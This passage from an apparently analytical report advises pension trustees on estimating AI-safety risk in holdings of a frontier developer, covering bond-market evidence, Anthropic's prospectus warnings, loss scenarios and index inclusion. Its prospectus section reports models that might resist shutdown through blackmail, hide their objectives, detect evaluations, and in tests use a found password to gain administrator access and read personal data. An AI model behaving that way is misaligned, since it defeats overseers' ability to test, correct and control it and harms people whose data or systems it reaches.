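There is even less evidence from share prices after AI incidents. In the best-known case, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February 2023 after its Bard chatbot made a factual error in promotional material. Microsoft had shown off its own AI search engine the day before, so investors may have been reacting to a stronger rival rather than to the mistake, which harmed nobody. The break-ins of July 2026 would be a much better test, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares at the time. A researcher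 could look at listed companies that owned part of either developer, though their other businesses would obscure all but a very large effect.

### Whether markets expect transformative AI at all

Economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish look for a broader sign in interest rates. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, a 2024 working paper, they argue that long-term real rates (interest rates after inflation) should rise if investors expect AI either to make people very rich or to kill them. As *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) summarises the reasoning, saving is less important if the future will bring complete abundance or if nobody will exist.

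A textbook equation makes the argument precise:

real rate = ρ + γ*g* + *x*.

Here ρ is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer, and *x* is the annual chance of extinction. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1.5 and growth at 2%, the rate is 4%. If people expected AI to raise growth to 10%, the rate would be 16%. A 10% chance of extinction over a decade would add only about one percentage point, so the method detects expectations of rapid growth more easily than expectations of extinction.

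When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in 2023, they inferred from low long-term interest rates that markets did not expect transformative AI in the next 30 years. Those rates may not be reliable enough to support that inference. An investor who is sure of extinction can profit only by borrowing now and spending the money before it happens, and few lenders will make such loans on a large scale. The equation also leaves out uncertainty about growth, which leads people to save more as a precaution and pushes rates down.

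Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied how bond yields changed around 30 major model releases by four frontier laboratories between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds, including inflation-protected bonds, fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that were good news about the pace of AI progress, as measured by a crowdsourced forecast.

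Hopes of abundance should have the opposite effect. In the earlier version of their study, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) concluded that investors must have lowered either their expectations of growth or their estimate of the chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity. Either is an odd response to faster progress in AI. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, published by the newsletter thetwocents and written with the finance scholars Howard Kung and James Paron, questions whether lower growth expectations are the full explanation. Another possible explanation is that people who fear for their jobs save more after an impressive release. Andrews and Farboodi's model can't capture this because it treats the economy as one average saver.

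The study is decent evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, although other news also moves yields over several weeks. It can't help a trustee value a developer's shares, because the accidents that matter to a pension fund's choices are those short of extinction, and they would barely affect long-term US interest rates.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX's took 38 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta. But Quantinuum, which builds quantum computers, used 50,400, so a long section doesn't necessarily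 mean the product is unusually dangerous. Lawyers have good reason to include too much, because investors can sue over a serious risk that a prospectus left out.

Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it, weaponize it or let it act with great autonomy. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company admits people "within our organization" share this concern. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

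The company also writes that AI models could "resist shutdown" and might use blackmail to keep themselves running. Mills reports that AI models, including Anthropic's own, have already behaved in ways that resemble blackmail. CBS News adds that models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate".

The passages on testing may matter most to investors, because they concern how far to trust the company's other assurances. Anthropic says its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that a draft circulated in September was blunter. The draft said that models may detect when Anthropic is evaluating them, and called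 this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

Several warnings describe a direct route to financial loss:

- A catastrophic incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover.
- An accident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models did no harm.
- Capabilities may advance faster than the company can develop and check the matching safeguards.

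The second of these makes it hard for a trustee to avoid the risk by choosing the most careful developer. If the example fund replaced its stake with shares in a rival, a failure at either company could still hurt it.

Anthropic's most specific disclosure is that four of its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills describes one case in which a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed system settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic says it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. Most of this had been public since July, so investors probably learned little from the disclosure.

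The September draft said even less about spending. Hindustan Times reports that the draft called safety work "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, but gave no figure for the cost. Anthropic had said separately that safety took about 6% of the computing power for its AI research in one sample week in July. That figure could be more useful to an investor comparing developers than another page describing risks.

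### Critics of the filing

Some readers think Anthropic's filing understated the danger, including the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who says in his newsletter thezvi that the company is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering, and plays down how much Anthropic would be willing to pay for safety. In his view, Anthropic wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

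His complaint about emphasis is fair, but 93 pages that mention extinction and blackmail hardly conceal the risks. A prospectus is also narrower than a safety report, because it has to describe what could hurt shareholders. David Hsu, a Wharton School professor quoted by CBS News, sees a governance problem in the company wanting investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research is more concerned with growth. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), he says the immediate question for investors is what "model misbehavior" means for the company's ability to scale, which is the financial factor a trustee could act on.

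The warnings may even help to sell the shares. Anthropic emphasises safety to attract business customers, and describing the dangers in detail makes a company look as if it understands them. Investors may therefore have gained confidence in the management even as the warnings made them more worried about the technology.

### From $83 to $121

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. Two weeks after trading began, they were worth almost half as much again.

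| Date in 2026 | Share price | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | $83.00 | Orders for about six times the shares available |
| 19 November, open | $111.50 | First trade on Nasdaq |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | Major US indexes at seven-month lows |
| 24 November | Below $83.00 | First fall below the offer price |
| 25 November, low | $73.85 | End of the first week of trading |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | Six-session rally |

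The first-day figures come from The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports the falls of 24 and 25 November and the rally. UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut* reports that the price reached a record $122.18 on 3 December before closing at $121.04.

Of these prices, only the $83 offer price determined how much Anthropic received. Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* reports that the company and some existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion, including the extra shares that its banks had an option to buy, and that about $91.6 billion of this went to Anthropic. If the warnings had lowered the offer price by 1%, Anthropic would have received about $916 million less. Later trading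 moves money between investors, though it affects the terms on which Anthropic could sell more shares.

Companies usually sell their first shares for less than the market will pay, partly to reward investors for accepting uncertainty. In *The Information Content of IPO Prospectuses* (2010), Hanley and Hoberg separated text that repeats other recent prospectuses from text specific to the company. They found smaller first-day gains where more of the text was specific to the company. Anthropic's shares gained 17% on their first day, so the company raised about $15.6 billion less than it would have by selling at that day's closing price. But American listings since 1980 have gained just under 20% on average on their first day, so Anthropic's gain doesn't suggest that investors wanted an unusual reward for safety risk.

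The valuation had also moved a great deal before the listing. In early October, about a week after Reuters reported the draft's warnings about extinction and blackmail, prospective buyers still thought a valuation of up to $2 trillion could be fair. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, they cut this to $1.4–1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances later that month, and to $1.2–1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 index fell by 6.4% on 5 November. The public filing appeared in the same month as the briefing, so the first cut could in principle reflect both. The order of events suggests the finances were the cause, since the same kind of warnings had not visibly lowered the valuation in September.

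### Why the price does not reveal the effect

After the listing, the price rose 65% from its low on 25 November to its high on 3 December. The risk factors were the same on both days, so new safety disclosure in the prospectus can't explain the rise.

Investors had also long known about the dangers. Amodei had given his estimate publicly, and Anthropic had described its break-ins in July. On 10 September, Semafor journalists tried drafting the extinction warning themselves in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). Prices move only when investors learn something they did not already expect, so even a very important warning might have had no visible effect when the filing came out.

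Other news was large enough to hide any effect of the risk disclosures on the share price. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) links the fall in the wider market on 19 November to worries about the outlook for AI. The National mentions rising infrastructure costs and Jensen Huang's departure from Nvidia. Early trading in a new share also depends on who can trade. Index funds have to buy at any price, and most existing shareholders can't sell until their lock-up agreements expire in stages around the first earnings reports. PitchBook, a data company that had valued the shares at $79, expects 2027 to be the weakest year in its forecast because of who can trade and when, not because it foresees an accident.

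Under the Fifth Third ruling, an American trustee can still rely on the market price without having to work out how much of it reflects safety.

### A study that could isolate it

A useful test would need safety news that surprises investors and is released separately from other news, at a time known to the minute. A prospectus or annual report is unsuitable because it also contains financial results. An unscheduled incident report would be better. Suppose the developer's shares typically move 5% a day for reasons unrelated to the market, and a serious incident report lowers their price by 2%. A researcher could learn almost nothing from a single report and would need about 49 to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

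Companies that depend on an AI developer could supply more data. When Anthropic discloses an incident, a researcher could compare the share prices of listed firms that have built their products on Claude with those of similar firms that use another model. If only the first group's prices fell, a sector-wide slump could not be the cause. But prices within that group would tend to move together, so 200 firms would provide far fewer than 200 independent observations.

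Option prices could show what kind of loss investors fear. For example, a contract might pay $1 if the developer's shares halve within a year. If its price rose from three cents to four in the hour after an incident report, investors would be acting as if a crash had become about one percentage point more likely. That would raise the expected loss on the example fund's $2 billion stake by about $10 million over the year. The contract's price would overstate the chance of a crash because it includes a reward for bearing the risk, but the change within the hour would still be informative.

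An experiment would give the clearest evidence of cause. Researchers could give professional investors the same financial statements for a fictional developer and randomly add a general warning, a specific account of failed tests, or nothing. Each investor would name a price for the shares and the return they would require. The answers would be hypothetical, and people tend to name higher prices when they don't have to pay them. But researchers could separate the two effects in Lambert, Leuz and Verrecchia's theory by asking investors what payoff they expect and how sure they are of it.

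## Estimating a risk that has no loss history

Because share prices don't show what a safety failure would cost, a board has to make its own estimate. Investors usually start from past returns, measuring how widely a price has moved and assuming it will move similarly in future. *Stress testing*, by Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, cautions that such measures may miss the effect of extreme events. The method can hardly be applied to AI developers.

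### Why past losses are a poor guide

By early December 2026 Anthropic's shares had traded for two weeks, too short a period to estimate the risk from price movements. Counting accidents instead helps only a little. Suppose five developers had each operated for five years without a year-long halt to their sales. If the chance of a halt were 11% a year for each of them, a clean record would still occur about one time in 20. An investor therefore can't use the record to tell an annual risk of 0.1% from one of 10%.

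That calculation also assumes nothing changes from year to year. An insurer can use last year's car accidents to price next year's policies because cars and drivers change slowly, but AI developers release new models every few months. Anthropic warns that some abilities could emerge during training and go unnoticed until after release, according to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors*. Models may also detect a test and behave differently during it, so a long run of passed tests is weaker evidence of safety than a long run of safe flights.

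Insurers can cover rare losses if the losses strike different customers at different times. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400–500 million at one company. But aicentral's *The coverage gap* explains that they can't price a fault in a widely used model that causes thousands of claims at once. Investors therefore have no premium from which to estimate the risk of a catastrophic AI accident. If an insurer did charge $20 million for $1 billion of cover, an investor could infer that the insurer put the chance of a full claim below 2%.

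The developer holds most of the evidence. Kierans and colleagues point out that verifying a model's safety falls largely to the company that built it or to evaluators under contract.

### A procedure for estimating the loss

Norway's fund has a similar difficulty with wars and trade disputes. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* (2026) describes how the bank maps these risks once a year and writes scenarios for the ones that could hurt the fund most. It chooses indicators to watch, gives each possible course of events a probability, and reviews the probabilities every quarter. A pension board could adapt this to AI safety in five steps:

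1. List scenarios that would cost the fund money and that its members would survive, since extinction gives no reason to prefer one investment to another.
2. Estimate how much of its value the holding would lose in each scenario.
3. Give each scenario a range of probabilities.
4. Find the probability at which the board would change its decision.
5. Set dates for reviewing the estimate, and list the events that would bring a review forward.

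The example fund's board has $2 billion in the developer. All the inputs here are invented. The board puts a 10% chance on a halt in the coming year that stops the developer selling its main models for 12 months, and expects the shares to lose 40% if that happens. It puts a 2% chance on a major liability event, such as a model disabling hospital networks in several countries, which would cost the shares 80%. If one accident led to both, the board would count only the liability event, so that it can add the two expected losses:

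$2 billion × (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.02 × 0.80) = $112 million.

The halt accounts for $80 million of this and the liability event for $32 million. The total is 5.6% of the holding but only 0.11% of the fund.

To see what the estimate means for the decision, the board also needs the return it would earn if nothing went wrong. Suppose, as in the earlier example for American plans, that the shares return 12% in a year without an incident and the rest of the portfolio returns 8%. If *h* is the chance of a halt and *l* the chance of a liability event, the shares' expected return is

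0.12 − 0.52*h* − 0.92*l*.

The multipliers, 0.52 and 0.92, include both the fall in price after an incident and the 12% gain the fund misses. The table shows the results with both probabilities divided by three and with both multiplied by three.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a 12-month halt | 3.3% | 10% | 30% |
| Chance of a major liability event | 0.67% | 2% | 6% |
| Expected loss on $2 billion | $37 million | $112 million | $336 million |
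| Expected return on the shares | 9.7% | 5.0% | −9.1% |

The shares' expected return beats the 8% available elsewhere only in the low case. If the board keeps its estimate of the chance of a liability event at 2%, the shares are expected to return the same 8% when the chance of a halt is about 4.2%. If a halt is more likely than that, selling raises the fund's expected return.

### What a year's halt would cost

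Investors can use Anthropic's published figures to judge whether a 40% loss is reasonable. Most of the company's costs would continue during a halt, because it has promised to pay for computing capacity whether or not it uses it. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a count of $111 billion promised to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft "regardless of actual usage". According to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026), about 80% of the $518 billion of commitments in an early draft of the prospectus was fixed regardless of use. The total has since grown to $895.4 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. A year of those payments would total about $37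 billion, though Anthropic could still use the machines for research during a halt.

Even so, Anthropic could probably survive a year without sales. The Tech Portal reports that the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it raised $107 billion in November. Operating costs for a year at the third-quarter rate would be about $70 billion, and commitments due within 12 months are about the same. The two figures overlap, and even their sum of about $140 billion is well below the $239 billion available. The larger danger is that lenders could demand early repayment. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that slower growth could put it at risk of default under its financing agreements.

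Shareholders would lose money even if the company survived. If the halt delayed all future profits by a year, a 12% discount rate would make the company worth about 11% less. A year's costs of $70 billion would take off another 4% if the company was worth $1.75 trillion beforehand. The other 25 points of the board's 40% would have to come from customers who moved to rivals and stayed there. That is plausible, because Observer's columnist thinks several models can do most business tasks equally well. But if a government halted every developer at once, customers would have no rival to move to, and the company's loss might be closer to 15%.

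### Lawsuits, insurance and limited liability

Eight states (Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana) filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Most of their allegations concern what ChatGPT told children and vulnerable adults, but the states also cite the break-ins by OpenAI's models. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* cautions that allegations alone don't establish liability.

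The best guide to the possible cost is the $18 billion settlement over teenagers' social media addiction that Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* says Meta agreed to in August. A payment of that size would be about 1% of the value of a $1.75 trillion developer and would cost the example fund about $21 million. A 20% chance of such a payment would add only $4 million to the expected loss. An 80% fall in the shares would therefore require something far worse than a consumer-protection suit.

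One remedy the states seek could cost OpenAI more than damages would. According to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI*, they want the courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it shows that those models are aligned with human values. Zvi Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve such self-improvement. Such an order would work like a halt, so the board should also consider lawsuits when it estimates the chance of a halt.

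Insurance would cover little of a large claim. OpenAI had about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks when the Financial Times looked into it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. OpenAI may have bought more since, but $300 million would pay less than 2% of a settlement like Meta's. The same article says OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money for claims, in which case shareholders would bear the losses. Anthropic warns that it may be unable to get insurance for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*.

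Companies that use AI are losing cover as well. National Law Review's *Client Alert* explains that in January 2026 the body that drafts standard American policy wording introduced optional clauses excluding harm from generative AI. Rosanes (2026) reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that insurers had 2,369 records of such exclusions in force by August. Many AI losses still fall under ordinary policies, as the law firm Jones Day points out in *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026). For instance, employment practices insurance may cover losses from a biased hiring tool. But a business whose insurer refuses to pay has more reason to sue the developer.

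The board doesn't need to estimate the full damage from the worst accidents, because limited liability caps the fund's loss on the shares at $2 billion. If an accident at a $1.75 trillion company caused $5 trillion of damage, victims, taxpayers and others would bear at least $3.25 trillion of it. The $112 million estimate therefore doesn't measure the danger to the public.

### A stress in which shares and bonds fall together

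An expected loss is an average, so the board also needs to know how the whole fund would fare in a very bad year. Norway's fund publishes a scenario called "AI correction", in which spending on AI fails to make companies more productive. In the edition for the end of 2025, the fund's shares fall by 53%, its bonds gain 10% and the fund loses 35% overall. The bonds gain because the scenario assumes central banks cut interest rates.

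That help might not arrive. British inflation is heading towards 5% in 2027 and the Bank of England has started raising rates, according to Milliken and Seers's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. Hedge funds have also borrowed heavily to buy shares, and the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that their positions link the share market to government bonds. A fund that lost money on AI shares might have to sell bonds to repay its lenders. In the Bank's July 2026 model of a sharp fall in AI shares, nearly half the damage to the British economy came through bond markets, according to Reporter.gr's *Τράπεζα της Αγγλίας*.

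For a harsher test, the board can combine the fall in shares from Norway's AI scenario with the 15% fall in bonds from its regional debt crisis scenario. Norges Bank Investment Management doesn't publish this combination, but it says that scenarios tend to overlap in reality, which would make losses larger. In the table, the example fund has $70 billion in shares, including shares in the developer, and $30 billion in bonds.

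| Stress | Shares | Bonds | Fund's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's AI correction | −53% | +10% | $34.1 billion |
| Same fall in shares, with bonds falling too | −53% | −15% | $41.6 billion |
| Repeat of January–September 2022 | −21.5% | −14.4% | $19.4 billion |

The 2022 figures come from Norway's simulation of how its current portfolio would have performed when central banks raised rates, so a bond loss of about 15% has a recent precedent. The fall in shares would be larger than the 41% simulated for the 2008–09 financial crisis.

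None of these scenarios starts with an AI accident. But Norges Bank Investment Management notes that many of the largest companies in its index depend on the same things, including American technology regulation. Severe new rules after an accident could hurt many of them at once. The developer's own shares would account for only $1–2 billion of the $41.6 billion loss, so selling them beforehand would avoid very little of it.

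### Questions for the developer

Trustees can narrow some of these ranges by asking questions. In the table, the questions about control draw on Calvello's list in Institutional Investor, and the questions about money follow from the two scenarios.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a training run or a release, and when did they last do so? | A dated record of a stop, with the reason | Chance of either event |
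| How long do staff take to notice a model's unauthorised actions? | An incident log with start and discovery dates | Chance of a liability event |
| Which outsiders have tested the models, and with what access? | The testers' own report and the terms of their work | Chance of either event |
| Do the models behave the same way outside tests? | A comparison of test results with monitored use | How far to trust the other test results |
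| Which payments continue during a halt, and what could lenders demand? | Payment schedules and the default clauses in loans | Loss in a halt |
| What would insurers pay after an accident? | Policy limits and exclusions | Loss in a liability event |
| Who pays if a customer's system harms someone else? | The liability clauses in customer contracts | Loss in a liability event |

Every developer will say that someone can stop a release, so a record of an actual stop is better evidence than the developer's answer. It shows that the person used the power when it cost money. A completed checklist is weaker evidence. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance. They consider aviation a better model because its software standards require records that regulators can audit.

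A listed company generally can't give one investor important facts that it withholds from the others, so trustees should expect some refusals. They can still ask the company to publish the information. A refusal to disclose insurance limits is weak evidence of danger, since the company may not want claimants to know how much they could collect. If a developer couldn't say how long it takes to detect an intrusion, that would be a better reason to raise the estimated chance of a liability event.

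### Using expert forecasts

The best-known expert forecasts concern human extinction, so they are of little use to the board. The board should ask forecasters about events that would change the value of its holding, and word the questions so that somebody can later check the answers. For example, will any government stop a frontier developer from selling its main model for at least 12 months, starting before the end of 2027? Lawyers who follow regulation may answer that better than AI researchers, who should know more about how a model might escape its controls.

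Suppose three experts put the chance of a halt in the coming year at 0.5%, 4% and 20%. Their average is 8.2%, which is above the 4.2% break-even point and suggests selling, but their median is 4%, just below it. The choice between an average and a median could decide what happens to $2 billion, so the board should see all three forecasts and the reasons for them. It should ask why one expert's estimate is 40 times another's. The experts may disagree about how often accidents will happen, or only about how governments would respond.

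Adding experts helps less than it seems to if they have all read the same reports. Experts may also have interests of their own, such as shares in a developer or a campaign to regulate it. Because long halts are rare, the board could wait decades to learn who forecasts them well. It can find out sooner by asking the same people about more frequent events, such as whether a developer will disclose another unauthorised intrusion within three months.

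### The objection that the numbers are invented

Multiplying guesses gives a result that looks more reliable than it is. A trustee who reads "$112 million" in a board paper may forget that the 10% behind it was somebody's judgment. Some boards might prefer to describe the risk only in words.

But a board that leaves out the numbers still has to decide whether to keep the shares. If it accepts the other inputs and keeps the shares for their return, it is in effect assuming that the chance of a halt is below 4.2%. The break-even method makes that assumption explicit without requiring a precise forecast. Trustees don't need to agree on a figure if they all put the chance between 6% and 30%, or all between 0.1% and 2%, because each range falls entirely on one side of 4.2%.

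The break-even point also depends on invented inputs, though it varies less than the forecasts do. If the shares lost 20% in a halt instead of 40%, the break-even point would rise to 6.8%, and if they lost 60%, it would fall to 3%. The board's forecast return for a year without an incident is a bigger concern. If that return were about 15.5% instead of 12%, the shares would match the rest of the portfolio even with the central probabilities. The shares might offer such a return if the market had already priced in the risk.

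In the example, the board's estimates of the probability of a halt range from 3.3% to 30%, which includes the break-even point. The board can't settle the decision with this method, but it can estimate what better information would be worth. If it considered the three cases equally likely, it would sell. If it knew for certain that the low case was true, it would keep the shares and earn about $33 million more over the year. Since the low case has a one-in-three chance of being true, the board should pay no more than about $11 million for a perfect answer, and much less for the imperfect answers it can get.

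### When to review the estimate

A year without a halt should reassure the board very little. If the board gives equal weight to annual halt probabilities of 3.3%, 10% and 30%, its average estimate is 14.4%, and one such year lowers that only to 12.9%. The board will learn more from evidence about the developer and its models than from the absence of a disaster.

Estimated losses can change quickly even when the scenario stays much the same. The estimated loss to Norway's fund in its AI scenario rose from 18% to 35% between the 2024 and 2025 editions, as the market became more concentrated and the assumptions more severe. Quarterly reviews, like Norway's, would suit an industry that changes this fast. The board should also review its estimate if the developer reports a serious incident, an insurer withdraws cover, or a court rules in one of the states' suits. Norges Bank Investment Management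 warns that losses have often already happened before investors can act, so the board should agree in advance what it will do if its estimate crosses the break-even point.

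## Choosing what to do: buying, excluding, voting and engaging

The example fund's board has an estimate that could justify either keeping or selling the developer's shares, and it must still decide what to do with the $2 billion. It could hold the shares at their index weight, hold fewer, or hold none. It could also refuse to buy new shares, use its votes, press the company for changes or, in a private fund, write conditions into the contract. A board that makes no decision usually ends up with the index weight, because index funds buy a new developer's shares automatically.

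### How index funds come to own a new developer

An index fund generally has to buy a company when the index provider adds it, regardless of the price or how serious the risks in its prospectus are. Nasdaq and FTSE Russell changed their rules in 2026 to admit very large new listings sooner, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes*.

The Nasdaq-100 covers 100 of the largest non-financial companies listed on Nasdaq. Newly listed companies used to wait at least three months to join it (Bloomberg Government, *SpaceX, Big IPOs Are Set to Gain Fast Entry to Nasdaq 100*, 2026). Since 1 May 2026, a company that would rank in the top 40 can join after 15 trading days. Nasdaq ranks the company at the close of its seventh trading day and announces the result on the tenth (Nasdaq, 2026). Index funds normally buy the shares by the close of the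 fifteenth.

Anthropic's tenth trading day was 3 December, and Nasdaq announced the company's entry. The fifteenth would be 10 December, but Nasdaq chose to add it with the annual review later in the month.

| Index | Date Anthropic joins | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| MSCI Global Standard | Close of 30 November 2026 | Large enough on its first day of trading |
| Russell 1000 | 14 December 2026 | Freely traded shares rank in the top 500 by value |
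| Nasdaq-100 | 21 December 2026 | Ranks in the top 40 by total value |
| FTSE All-World | 21 December 2026 | Fast entry for large listings |
| S&P 500 | Late 2027 at the earliest | Profit in the latest quarter and over the latest four combined |

The MSCI and FTSE dates come from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*, and the Russell date from Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100* (2026). New York City's pension funds track the Russell 3000, which includes every company in the Russell 1000, so they should become Anthropic shareholders in mid-December. Anthropic will take longer to join the S&P 500 because it lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, mostly through an accounting charge on its convertible notes.

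Anthropic's index weight will be small at first. Only about 6% of its shares trade freely, and most index providers ignore the rest when they set weights, according to Morningstar's analysis in Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock’s $1.5T Debut Won’t Immediately Move The Needle*. Nasdaq, however, counts up to three times the value of the freely traded shares. In its example, a $1 trillion company has sold 6% of its shares, worth $60 billion. Nasdaq would base the company's weight on $180 billion, which was about 1% of the index in March 2026. Funds tracking the index with $600 billion would then buy $6 billion of the shares, a tenth of those available.

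JPMorgan expects Nasdaq-100 funds to buy about $12.7 billion of Anthropic stock, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). More than $800 billion tracks the index, so the estimate implies a weight of about 1.6%.

The index weight will rise as existing shareholders become free to sell. Most have agreed to hold their shares for up to 180 days after the listing, until mid-May 2027, and the founders and other large holders for up to a year. A board that accepts the index weight in December is therefore accepting a larger stake later, and should ask its manager how large it might become.

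Index buying doesn't guarantee a higher price. SpaceX's shares fell by nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq-100 in July, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026). The dates when companies join an index are public, so traders can buy shares beforehand and sell them to index funds when the funds need them.

Some state officials have complained about having no choice. In May 2026 ten attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to vet OpenAI's listing documents carefully, partly because state pension funds would probably be "forced buyers", according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). They were worried about Sam Altman's personal investments rather than AI safety. State finance officials from Oregon, Illinois and Maryland objected to the faster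 index rules in the case of SpaceX, according to a repost by ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle. An index provider could respond by restoring a longer wait, which would give every fund tracking its index more time to study a developer before buying its shares.

### Holding the index weight, or less

Holding the index weight requires no forecast, costs little, and lets the fund keep its votes. It also fits the American courts' view that a fiduciary may usually trust a market price. It is a reasonable default for a board whose estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point.

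But the trustees chose the index, so they remain responsible for what it contains. Its weights depend on market value and on when insiders may sell, not on how much AI safety risk the members can bear. If the fund invests through a pool with other clients, the manager can't change the weight for just one client, so the board would need its own account or a different index.

Cutting the stake from 2% to 1% suits a board that suspects the market has underpriced the danger but isn't sure. Under the central estimates in the earlier example, the cut would raise the fund's expected return by about $30 million a year. If the low estimates were right, it would cost about $17 million. The board would still own $1 billion of shares and could vote them.

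### What exclusion would do to the example fund

Suppose the board sells the whole stake and spreads the money across its other holdings. The fund's return then differs from the index return by

−2% × (developer's return − return on everything else).

Investors call the typical size of this difference the tracking error, and measure it as a standard deviation. If the gap between the developer's return and that of the rest has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points a year, the tracking error is 2% × 50, or one percentage point, which is $1 billion on a $100 billion fund.

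The $1 billion tracking error is the typical size of the gap between the fund and the index in either direction, not an expected loss. If the gap followed a bell curve centred on zero, the fund would trail the index by more than $1 billion in about one year in six and beat it by more than that equally often. The expected effect of exclusion depends on the forecast return, while the tracking error stays at $1 billion. If the developer's shares are expected to earn 12% and everything else 8%, exclusion costs an expected $80 million a year. Under the board's central estimates, which allow for a halt and a liability event, exclusion has an expected gain of about $60 million.

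A bell curve also hides an important asymmetry. The table shows what exclusion would do in a single year if everything else returned 8%.

| Developer's shares | Effect of exclusion on the fund |
|---|---|
| Lose all their value | Gain of $2.16 billion |
| Fall 40% | Gain of $960 million |
| Rise 12% | Loss of $80 million |
| Double | Loss of $1.84 billion |
| Triple | Loss of $3.84 billion |

By excluding a company, the fund can save at most the value of the stake and what that money would have earned elsewhere, while the gain it might miss has no upper limit. This is a reason to be cautious about excluding a young company whose future is very uncertain, though a board that thinks the stake is extremely unlikely to triple in value needn't give this reason much weight.

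Excluding the developer hardly changes the fund's total risk. Suppose the rest of the fund has a volatility of 15% a year, and the gap between the developer's return and the rest is uncorrelated with the market. The fund's volatility is then 15.03% with the developer and 15% without it. Exclusion makes the fund look riskier only when it is compared with the index. That comparison still matters, because a board that has excluded the shares and seen them double may come under pressure to buy them back at their peak price.

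Fifty points may be low for a new listing, given how widely Anthropic's shares swung in their first two weeks. If the gap were 100 points a year, the tracking error would be $2 billion.

Excluding one developer also leaves a fund with substantial indirect exposure. Amazon and Google each hold Anthropic stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal. A fund that excluded every large listed company with its own AI models would track its index much less closely. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX made up about 27% of the Nasdaq-100 before Anthropic's entry, based on weights reported by Mint. If the group's annual return typically differed from that of the rest of the index by 15 percentage points, a Nasdaq-100 fund that excluded the group would have a tracking error of about four points.

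Exclusion by a small minority of investors would raise the developer's cost of capital by only a basis point or two, and a fund that excluded the developer would give up its votes. Exclusion makes most sense for a board that has a financial reason to sell and doesn't expect to change the company.

### Declining a new issue

Buying newly issued shares gives money to the company, unlike buying existing ones, so refusing a new issue looks like the most direct way to withhold support from a careless developer.

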